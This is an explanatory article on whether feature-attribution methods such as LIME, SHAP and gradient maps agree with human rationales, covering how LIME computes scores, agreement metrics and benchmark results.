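# Do feature-attribution explanations such as LIME match human judgements of what a model relies on?

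## How LIME scores inputs and how agreement with people is measured

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The input might be a film review, a photograph or a row in a table of patients. Readers usually see the scores as a short list of words, a bar chart of table columns or, for a photograph, a heatmap called a saliency map.

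*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which became one of the most widely used feature-attribution methods. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 21,000 citations of that paper by January 2025 and lists uses of LIME in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

People who read an attribution tend to compare it with their own sense of what matters. If a model classifies a review as positive and LIME highlights "wonderful", the explanation looks right. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some treat agreement with people as the sign of a good explanation. Others think agreement is weak evidence about the model, because a model may rely on words that no person would consider relevant. Still others judge an explanation by what people can do with it.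 Each position depends on how the scores are computed and which human judgement a study compares them with.

### LIME for text

LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it uses only the model's outputs on altered inputs, not its internals. For text, LIME alters the input by deleting words. The April 2016 blog post *LIME* uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. LIME runs the model on "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie", "I hate" and so on. If the prediction changes mainly when "hate" is deleted, "hate" gets a large score.

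*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default procedure. For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies by default. For each copy, it draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, picks *s* of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. For each copy $x_i$, it records the model's output $f(x_i)$, usually the probability of one class, and a list of zeros and ones, $z_i$, with a one for each word still present.

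LIME can remove a word from a text in more than one way. By default, the LIME package deletes the word everywhere it occurs. For classifiers that use word order, the user can choose to treat each position separately, and the package then puts a meaningless placeholder where the word stood. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical comparison of LIME with other explanation methods, also defines removal as replacing the word, in this case with the token for an unknown word. The choice can affect the scores, because a language model receives a different input when words are deleted than when placeholders replace them.

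LIME then weights the copies by their similarity to the original text. The weight of copy *i* is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the expression in the inner brackets is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, both written as lists of zeros and ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words gets a weight of 0.50, a copy that has lost three quarters gets 0.14, and an empty text gets 0.0003. These weights put the "local" in the method's name. LIME tries to describe how the model behaves near this one text, and it makes no promise about other texts.

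The last step fits a linear model to the weighted copies:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

LIME gives each word *j* a number $\beta_j$, its attribution, so that the sum of the numbers for the words present in a copy is as close as possible to the model's output for that copy. Errors on copies more similar to the original text get more weight. The second term, a ridge penalty, pulls the numbers towards zero, but it has little effect with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words.

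Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations short enough to read, so they capped the number of words at *K*. Their version selects *K* words with the lasso, a regression technique that drops weak predictors, and then refits the weights on those words alone. The current package shows ten words by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words to the linear model one at a time; otherwise it keeps the words with the largest weights. The cap also limits how many words LIME and a person can both select.

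In the blog post's example of how to read the weights, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and gives one message a 0.57 probability of atheism. LIME assigns 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message header. Subtracting both weights from 0.57 gives 0.31, and the classifier's output does fall to about that level when the two words are removed. A LIME weight is therefore a prediction about the model's output that anyone with access to the model can check.

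Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, and the choice can change the sign of a word's weight. In one of their texts, the word "came" has a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Knab and colleagues count instability, which includes this variation between runs, among five recurring problems with LIME. Any figure for LIME's agreement with people therefore applies only to the settings used, and a careful study will average over several runs.

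### LIME for images and tables

LIME divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's developers, uses a photograph of a tree frog as an example. LIME greys out random patches many times and records the classifier's probability that each altered picture contains a tree frog. It then fits the weighted linear model to these probabilities and displays the patches with the highest positive weights, which lie mostly on the frog's face.

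*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default settings for images. LIME divides an image into patches, typically around 100, and makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every patch has a 50% chance of being replaced with its own average colour. The user usually sees the top five patches.

LIME's scores depend on both the fill colour and how the image is cut into patches. If a patch is already nearly uniform in colour, replacing it with its average changes almost nothing, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out that its score can be close to zero even when the model depends on it. They also analysed a simple detector that fires only when every pixel of a given shape is bright. When the shape falls across *p* patches, each patch gets a score of roughly $1/2^{p-1}$. A patch that contains the whole shape therefore scores about 1, but if the shape is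 split across four patches, each scores about 0.125, which is harder to distinguish from noise from the rest of the picture. A person asked to outline the shape would draw the same line in both cases.

Image patches cannot explain everything a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can account for that label, because the tone covers the whole photograph.

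LIME has to define "absent" differently for tables, since a patient always has some age and blood pressure. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains how the package handles numerical columns. LIME takes a training set, which need not be the one the model learned from, and divides each column into four bins with a quarter of the data in each. To make an altered row, it picks one of the four bins at random for every column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. A column counts as "present" if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore refers to ranges, for example that a value between 1.5 and 7.8 raised the prediction.

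Two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. LIME also draws each column independently, so it can combine an age of nine with a retirement pension. Such a row is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles real people.

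LIME is also less local for tables than for text. It weights an altered row by $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where *m* is the number of columns whose bin has changed and $\nu$ is the width. The package documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, while Garreau and von Luxburg give it as the square root of 0.75 times that number. A row that differs from the original in every column keeps a weight of 0.41 with the first width and 0.51 with the second, however many columns there are. The text version gives a copy with every word removed a weight of 0.0003.

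### Shapley values, gradient maps and Grad-CAM

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint profit among the players. In an attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the profit. The value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are available. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the output moves when *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those movements. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no features at all. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods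 for estimating them, and proved that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must score nothing, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much as before. LIME's similarity weights do not meet these conditions in general, though Lundberg and Lee found different weights with which the same kind of regression returns Shapley values. SHAP fills in the unavailable features by averaging over data, and the choice of data is a dispute of its own.

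Gradient maps require access to the inside of the model. The method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Plotting the size of each derivative at its pixel's position gives the saliency map. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME needs a thousand queries. However, a derivative describes only tiny changes. When a model is very confident, its output curve is often nearly flat, so the derivatives can be small even for an object that the prediction depends on entirely. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's score for a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

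Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of learned filters. In the last layer, each filter produces a small grid showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a filter's grid and averages these derivatives into one weight for the filter. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image, which produces a smooth blob. In a common network, the last grid measures 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. The map can therefore show that the model responded to a dog's head, but it is too coarse to pick out the ear. Smooth blobs also tend to fit the boxes that people draw around objects, unlike speckled gradient maps,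 and this can raise measured agreement for reasons unrelated to the model.

### A worked example: "not bad"

A sentiment model might give a probability of 0.8 that the text "not bad" is positive, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for an empty text.

In the simplest case, a linear fit weights all four texts equally. The score of "not" is then the average output with the word minus the average without it: (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. The same calculation for "bad" gives (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.

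A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over both possible orders. Adding "not" first moves the output from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. Adding it second moves the output from 0.1 to 0.8, a change of 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and 0.4, so its value is 0. The plain fit always gives the same scores as Shapley values when there are two words, but generally not when there are three or more.

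A simpler method deletes one word at a time from the full text and scores each word by how much the output falls. Deleting "not" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, so its score is 0.7. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, so its score is 0.4.

LIME's similarity weights change the scores considerably. If each of the four texts enters the fit once, with the default weights for text, the empty text gets almost no weight. The fit then has three numbers to determine from the three remaining texts, so the line passes nearly exactly through them and the scores become 0.70 and 0.40. A real run would give somewhat different scores because LIME's sampler does not draw the four texts equally often.

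| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, all four texts equal | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 |
| Deleting one word from the full text | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Linear fit with LIME's default text weights, each text once | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A person asked which words make the phrase positive would probably mark both. The last two rows of the table also give credit to both words, while the first two give it to only one. All four rows describe the same model and are calculated correctly. The word "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 after "not", so its score is 0 or 0.4 depending on which comparisons the method averages. The linear form is also part of the problem, because a score for a single word cannot show that the two words work as a pair. With equal weights, the fit predicts 0.6 for both "not bad" and "not", and 0.3 for the other two texts, so all four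 predictions are off by 0.2.

Changing the kernel width can make LIME's scores match human judgements when they didn't before, even though the model is the same. This complicates any study that measures agreement between the two.

### Three human judgements

Studies that report "agreement with humans" have collected at least three different things under that name.

Researchers most often ask people which parts of the input they would use to do the task themselves. For example, an annotator reads a review, decides that it is positive and marks the words that justify the decision, which are called a human rationale. The annotator never sees the model, so the rationale records how a person reads reviews.

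A second approach, possible only for models simple enough to explain, is to tell people how a model works and ask them what it used. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They asked participants to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley formula gives 1 to each. In another task, three men earned five dollars together, an amount set by the highest number of questions any of them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, and the formula gives them $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. Their samples were small, with 30 people in one task and 52 in the other, and they compared the methods only with the most common answer, which doesn't show how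 many people answered differently.

Researchers can also show people an explanation and test what they conclude about the model. They usually ask people to predict the model's output from only the input and the explanation, a task called forward simulation. Simulatability is how well people predict the outputs after seeing explanations. Researchers can instead ask people to make a decision, such as which of two classifiers to deploy, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in the user studies of the original LIME paper.

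The three judgements differ for "not bad". An annotator doing the task marks both words. Someone who has studied the model's four outputs would say that "bad" lowers the output alone and raises it after "not". A reader who sees only the scores, 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", would reasonably conclude that the model ignores "bad" and predict that deleting it leaves the output at 0.8, but the output drops to 0.4. A method could do well on any one of these judgements and badly on the others. For instance, the result about the sickness score is evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit in a tiny model they fully understand, but not that SHAP will pick out the words an annotator marks in a film review.

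### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should evaluate an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A feature attribution is faithful if the output depends on the high-scoring parts of the input in proportion to their scores.

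An explanation can be plausible or accurate without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, produces a rationale for each prediction. The generator's output will sound like a person's reasons regardless of how the model made the prediction. In the atheism example, the weights on "Host" and "NNTP" are implausible, since no reader would cite a message header as evidence of someone's religion, but removing the words moved the output as LIME predicted. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a real reason for it, and an accurate explanation of a shortcut will look wrong to people.

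Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their pair of definitions and their graded view.

Researchers measure faithfulness and plausibility differently. To measure faithfulness, they often alter the input again. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the top-ranked words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low figure is good. If "not" is the single top-ranked word in "not bad", comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. To measure plausibility, researchers usually count the overlap between an explanation and human rationales. *REFER* (2023), which trains models to extract rationales, uses this overlap as its measure of plausibility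 and also averages faithfulness, plausibility and task accuracy into one score. Such a score can rise because the highlighted words match human rationales more closely, even if faithfulness stays the same or falls.

Overlap is a proxy for plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it. A highlighted word may convince a reader who would not have marked it herself, especially when a text contains several good reasons for the same verdict. An overlap score is safest read as a measure of similarity to annotators' marks, which is one part of plausibility.

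### Measures of agreement

In the ten-word review "This plot drags but the acting is wonderful and moving", people might mark "acting", "wonderful" and "moving", while LIME's top three words might be "wonderful", "moving" and "but". The two sets share two words, each has one word the other lacks, and six words appear in neither.

Precision is the share of the words LIME selected that people also marked, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the words people marked that LIME also selected, also 2/3. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. Intersection over union is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, here 2/4 = 0.5. It is never higher than F1 on the same marks.

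Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. LIME and the people both select two of the ten words and both leave out six, so their raw agreement is 0.8. But each selects 30% of the words, so by chance they would both select a word 9% of the time and both leave it out 49% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.58. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.8 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

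| Measure | Calculation | LIME | Average for three random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the two | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Intersection over union | 2/4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 | 0.52 | 0 |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. Three words picked at random from the ten would share at least two with the people's three about 18% of the time, which gives an F1 of at least 0.67. That score on one short review is therefore very weak evidence of agreement, and only an average over many texts means much. The chance level also depends on how many words people mark. If they had marked six of the ten, a random choice would have an expected precision of 0.6, so a method with a precision of 0.67 would be only slightly better than chance.

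The number of words LIME displays matters just as much, because it can change the scores even if the attribution stays the same. With the package's default of ten words, LIME would list the whole review, and precision would be 0.3, recall 1 and F1 0.46. If it showed only "wonderful", precision would be 1, recall 0.33 and F1 0.5.

Measures that use the full ranking need no cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues built *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of several language tasks with human rationales. For methods that score every word, they compute precision and recall as they lower the threshold, then take the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking would score roughly the share of words that people marked, which is 0.3 in the review above.

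If people grade words by importance instead of just marking them, a study can compare their ranking with LIME's using rank correlation. Spearman's version is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word *i* and *n* is the number of words. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In a ranking of five words, swapping the top two gives 0.9, while swapping the first and last gives −0.6. Swapping the two least important words lowers the correlation as much as swapping the two most important. This is a drawback for long texts, because most of their words are filler, and the order in which LIME or a person ranks "the" and "and" is noise.

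For images, a common measure is the share of total positive attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object. If 60% falls inside a box that covers a quarter of the image, the score is 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a map with equal positive attribution everywhere. A high score is nearly automatic when the box fills most of the image. A cruder test, the pointing game, checks only whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the box.

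Which method scores best can depend on the measure. ERASER's version of intersection over union compares whole stretches of text and counts a predicted stretch as a match only if it overlaps enough with one that people marked. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results on ERASER's film reviews for two versions of a model that selects its own rationale, one trained with human rationales and one without. Training with human rationales raises the F1 score for stretches from 1.2 to 12.4 out of 100 but lowers the F1 score for single words from 32.2 to 28.5. A likely reason is that the model trained without human rationales picks scattered words, many of them inside passages that people marked, but doesn't cover whole passages.

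Agreement scores also depend on what the annotators were asked to do. DeYoung and colleagues note that most of their human rationales are sufficient but not comprehensive, meaning that people marked enough text to justify the label and then stopped. If a review praises the acting in one sentence and the music in another, and the annotator marked only the first, an explanation that highlights only the music scores zero even though the music sentence also supports the label. Low precision against such rationales is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. For some of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues also collected comprehensive rationales for at least part of the test set to address this problem.

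### Dividing by inter-rater agreement

People also disagree with one another, and it seems unfair to expect LIME to match an annotator better than a second annotator would. Many researchers therefore treat the agreement between annotators as a ceiling and divide LIME's score by it. Suppose LIME's F1 against annotators averages 0.67 over many reviews. If two annotators reach 0.80 against each other, LIME's adjusted score is 0.67/0.80 = 0.84. If they reach only 0.60, the same LIME output gets 1.12, which is above the supposed ceiling of 1.

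A score can exceed 1 because LIME can resemble the typical annotator more closely than two annotators resemble each other. This can happen, for instance, if LIME always picks the obvious adjective while people differ in the extra words they add. The "ceiling" is therefore only a point of reference. Dividing by human agreement also makes vague tasks look easier, because every method scores higher when people agree less on what matters.

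Dividing LIME's F1 by the annotators' F1 also raises the chance level. If random words have an F1 of 0.30 and annotators have 0.60, random words score 0.50 after the division. To avoid this, a study can subtract the chance level from both numbers before dividing. With annotators at 0.80, LIME then scores (0.67 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 0.74, instead of 0.84, and random words score 0. Kappa already subtracts chance agreement, so a study can divide LIME's kappa directly by the annotators' kappa. For example, 0.52 divided by 0.65 gives 0.80.

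The human-agreement ceiling must also match the comparison. If a study tests LIME against the majority vote of five annotators, the average agreement between pairs of annotators is too low a ceiling, because a majority vote evens out individual differences and is easier to match than any one person's judgement. The study should instead compare LIME's agreement with how well a single annotator agrees with the majority of the others.

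## The view that a good explanation agrees with people

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions, but a sceptic can ask why anyone should want those conditions. Lundberg and Lee answered with a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their stated assumption was that "good model explanations should be consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model".

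Someone who fully understands a function knows how each input affects the output. If an attribution method credits the inputs differently than she does, her ignorance of the model can't be the reason. Either the method is misleading or it measures something she wouldn't have asked about.

### People who know the function

The survey asked people to divide a sickness score between two symptoms and five dollars among three men. Both functions fit in a sentence or two, and the Shapley answers are easy to work out by hand. The first symptom to arrive raises the sickness score from 0 to 5, and the second lowers it from 5 to 2. Each symptom arrives first in half of the orders, so its share is 1, the average of 5 and −3. The man with five correct answers adds $5 if he arrives before the man with four and $1 if he arrives after him, so he gets the average, $3. The man with four adds either $4 or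 nothing, so he gets $2, and the man with no correct answers gets nothing.

People's answers were closest to SHAP's in both tasks. The task with the three men also tested DeepLIFT, which measures how far each input is from a reference value and passes the difference back through a network's layers. DeepLIFT had a known difficulty with functions that take a maximum, which image networks often use.

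The survey's question probably helped SHAP, because it asked participants to divide credit for the output among the inputs, and SHAP's scores add up to the output. A linear fit that gives almost no weight to the patient with no symptoms, as LIME's default text weights would, gives each symptom −3. This correctly describes the effect of curing either symptom, which would raise the score by 3, but it isn't a possible way to divide a score of 2. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that people want an explanation to divide credit at all.

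Still, the participants knew the function, unlike those in almost all later studies of agreement. No one can understand a language model with a hundred million parameters well enough to report what it used, so researchers testing attributions on such models have had to ask people who know only the task.

### People who know only the task

The more common form of the view is that a good attribution agrees with human rationales. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) calls strong overlap with annotators "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected". It adds that similarity to human rationales can be desirable even when the selected rationale doesn't quite match the network's reasoning. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) assumed that users would find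 explanations easier to understand when they agreed closely with human rationales, but granted that such explanations might not account for the model's predictions.

The claim that agreement with people is a sign that the method has found the right words is separate from the claim that agreement benefits the reader whatever the model did. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) extends the second claim to fairness by averaging the agreement of SHAP and integrated gradients with human rationales separately for each demographic group and comparing the averages.

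Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built an early benchmark of this kind. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, five from each of 20 categories. Ten people drew a line on a tablet around the area most important for recognising the object. Mohseni and Ragan trimmed the drawings to the object's exact outline and added them up, so areas that more people chose counted for more. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine.

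None of these people saw an explanation before marking. Mohseni and Ragan preferred this because seeing one might sway people, and because the same marks can then be used to test any number of methods. They tried it on LIME with Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and got a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. They took the low precision to mean that LIME highlights irrelevant parts of images, such as two patches outside the cat in a cat photograph. This assumes that the classifier recognised the cat from the part of the image that shows it. They also tested no other method and gave no score for random patches, so the two figures don't show whether LIME did well or badly.

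*ERASER* gathers seven text datasets whose annotators followed quite different instructions. In one of them, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two short sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For pairs with neither relation, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A method that highlights a word in the first sentence of such a pair therefore loses points even if the model relied on that word. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes how workers annotated another of the seven, a set of commonsense questions. They marked the words that justified the correct answer, so their choices did not depend on what a model answered.

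Annotators in these datasets agree with each other fairly well. Cohen's kappa ranges from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking, although the fact-checking figure comes from 24 documents. For e-SNLI it is 0.74 over 9,807 pairs.

People agree less about hate speech. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three paid workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify the label, on average about five and a half words per post. Mathew and colleagues tried to return each post to the workers who had labelled it, but this was not always possible, so some workers justified a label they had not chosen.

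The labels are also uncertain, and if a label is wrong, the highlighted words are reasons for a wrong answer. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels doubtful, or 17% of the test set. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they may have been inclined to side with the classifier.

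### Which methods agree most with annotators

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six methods with the e-SNLI annotators. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with ten random seeds and kept the version whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. LIME and Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that groups words) alter the input. The other four methods use gradients: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and each of these multiplied by the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model.

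Their measure, agreement@k, takes the *k* highest-scoring words from each source. Each listed word is scored by the fraction of lists that include it, and the measure is the average of these scores. Two lists of four words with two words in common cover six words, so they score (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6 = 0.67. Two lists with no words in common still score 0.5, so scores look higher than on most other measures.

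With a fixed *k*, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with annotators more than the gradient methods did. Plain gradients came close, but Kamp and colleagues rank them below LIME and Partition SHAP in one passage and above them in another.

The lead of the methods that alter the input also depended on how many words each method could select. Kamp and colleagues let *k* vary with the sentence by selecting each word whose score was higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence's average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 words per sentence for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people had marked about 4. LIME, Partition SHAP and plain gradients lost their advantage, mainly because integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by embeddings improved. Changing *k* does not change the attributions, so part of the original ranking came from the cut-off.

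Atanasova and colleagues had found nearly the reverse order three years earlier. They tested three kinds of network, each trained from five random seeds, on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. They scored agreement by mean average precision. Like the area under the precision–recall curve in *ERASER*, this score is higher when a method ranks the words people marked above the rest. The table compares some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model, with those from *ERASER* for a classifier that adds another network on top of BERT.

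| Data | Source | LIME | Plain gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | *ERASER* | 0.513 | 0.416 | 0.357 |
| e-SNLI | Atanasova and colleagues | 0.465 | 0.614 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | *ERASER* | 0.280 | 0.385 | 0.259 |
| Film reviews | Atanasova and colleagues | 0.127 | 0.187 | 0.079 |
| Fact-checking | *ERASER* | 0.291 | 0.232 | 0.244 |
| Tweets | Atanasova and colleagues | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.573 |

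LIME is ahead in three rows and plain gradients in the other three, and the two sources rank them differently on e-SNLI. *ERASER* also scored attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Attention beat both LIME and gradients on five of the seven datasets. On the commonsense questions, LIME scored 0.544, below the 0.594 for random scores.

A small choice within a method can affect agreement with people more than the choice between methods. A gradient method produces one number for each dimension of a word's embedding (768 in BERT), and researchers must combine these into a single score. When Atanasova and colleagues multiplied gradients by embeddings and took the overall size of the result (its L2 norm), agreement on e-SNLI was 0.624, the best of any method with BERT. Taking the average instead lowered it to 0.356. They suspect that averaging so many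 values smooths out the differences between words. The drop of 0.27 is larger than the gap of 0.16 between LIME and the best gradient method. For plain gradients, the same choice made almost no difference.

Measurements from 2026 have not settled which method agrees best with people. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that attention agreed best with annotators on one hate-speech dataset, with an intersection over union of 0.38 and a word-level F1 of 0.60. On another, whose writers mix Hindi and English, LIME agreed best among methods showing a fixed number of words, scoring 0.27 and 0.45 on the same measures. LIME scores whole words, while gradient methods often score parts of words.

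*LIME-LLM* (2026) tests a variant of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps left by removed words, so that the sentence stays fluent. The variant agreed with human rationales better than LIME and Partition SHAP. On a set of film-review sentences, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.681, against 0.665 for integrated gradients. ROC-AUC is the chance that a word people marked ranks above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so both methods are nearer to guessing than to a perfect score. The variant does less well on precision–recall curves, because it spreads importance over phrases while annotators often marked a single word.

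*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP with the simplest method, deleting one word at a time, on short medical cases with warning signs planted in particular sentences. Among the top-ranked words, 55–56% fell inside those sentences for single-word deletion, 50–52% for LIME and 48–49% for SHAP, compared with 33% for a random ranking. Most cases contain only one or two warning signs, so deleting a key phrase changes the output directly, while Shapley values spread the credit over all the words present. Sharing out credit this way brought SHAP closest to people in Lundberg and Lee's survey, but it counts against SHAP here because the task is to mark the evidence.

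### When agreement is evidence of quality

Suppose an explanation selects a set of words *E*, people marked the set *H*, and the model relied on the set *M*. A benchmark measures how far *E* overlaps with *H*. Someone who wants to understand the model needs *E* to overlap with *M*. Intersection over union (IoU) connects the two, because one minus IoU behaves like a distance:

$$1-\mathrm{IoU}(E,M)\ \le\ \big(1-\mathrm{IoU}(E,H)\big)+\big(1-\mathrm{IoU}(H,M)\big).$$

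If the explanation matches people at 0.9 and people match the model at 0.9, the explanation must match the model at 0.8 or better. If both figures are 0.5, the explanation might not match the model at all. Ranking two methods requires people to match the model even more closely. If one method scores 0.5 against people and another 0.4, the first is certain to be closer to the model only if people match the model at more than 0.95.

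This is a worst case, and defenders of the view have a reasonable reply. LIME has no access to the annotators' marks, so if it picks out the same words far more often than chance, the most likely reason is that the model depends on those words and LIME is picking this up. The reply is weaker if a method can match people regardless of what the model has learned. Atanasova and colleagues tested this with untrained networks. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, plain gradients scored 0.411 on e-SNLI before any training, well above the 0.297 for random scores and close to LIME's 0.429 on the trained network. With untrained BERT, the gradients scored below random. The problem therefore depends on the network, and a study can check for it with little extra work by testing the method on an untrained one.

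Agreement with people is good evidence of an explanation's quality when *H* is close to *M*, which requires the model to be accurate. A model that gives the wrong answer presumably had reasons that no annotator would mark, and an explanation that reports those reasons should disagree with people. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* therefore counts only cases that the model classified correctly. This restriction made little difference on the medical cases, raising the figure for single-word deletion by about one and a half points and lowering the figure for SHAP by about the same amount.

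Across models, accuracy is only loosely connected to agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues report that BERT, their most accurate network, also agreed best with people. On tweets, however, a simpler convolutional network reached a top agreement score of 0.816 in their results, against 0.774 for BERT, although BERT classified the tweets better. An accurate model may also still rely on shortcuts.

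The text must also contain only one set of words that justifies the answer. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the annotator marked one. Deleting that insult lowered the model's probability of a personal attack by only 0.001, because the other insult was enough for the prediction. An explanation that highlighted only the unmarked insult would have scored zero for agreement with the annotator. People can also mark too few words to justify the answer. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked the release date but not the title. When the model was given only the marked words, its probability for its answer fell by more than 0.99.

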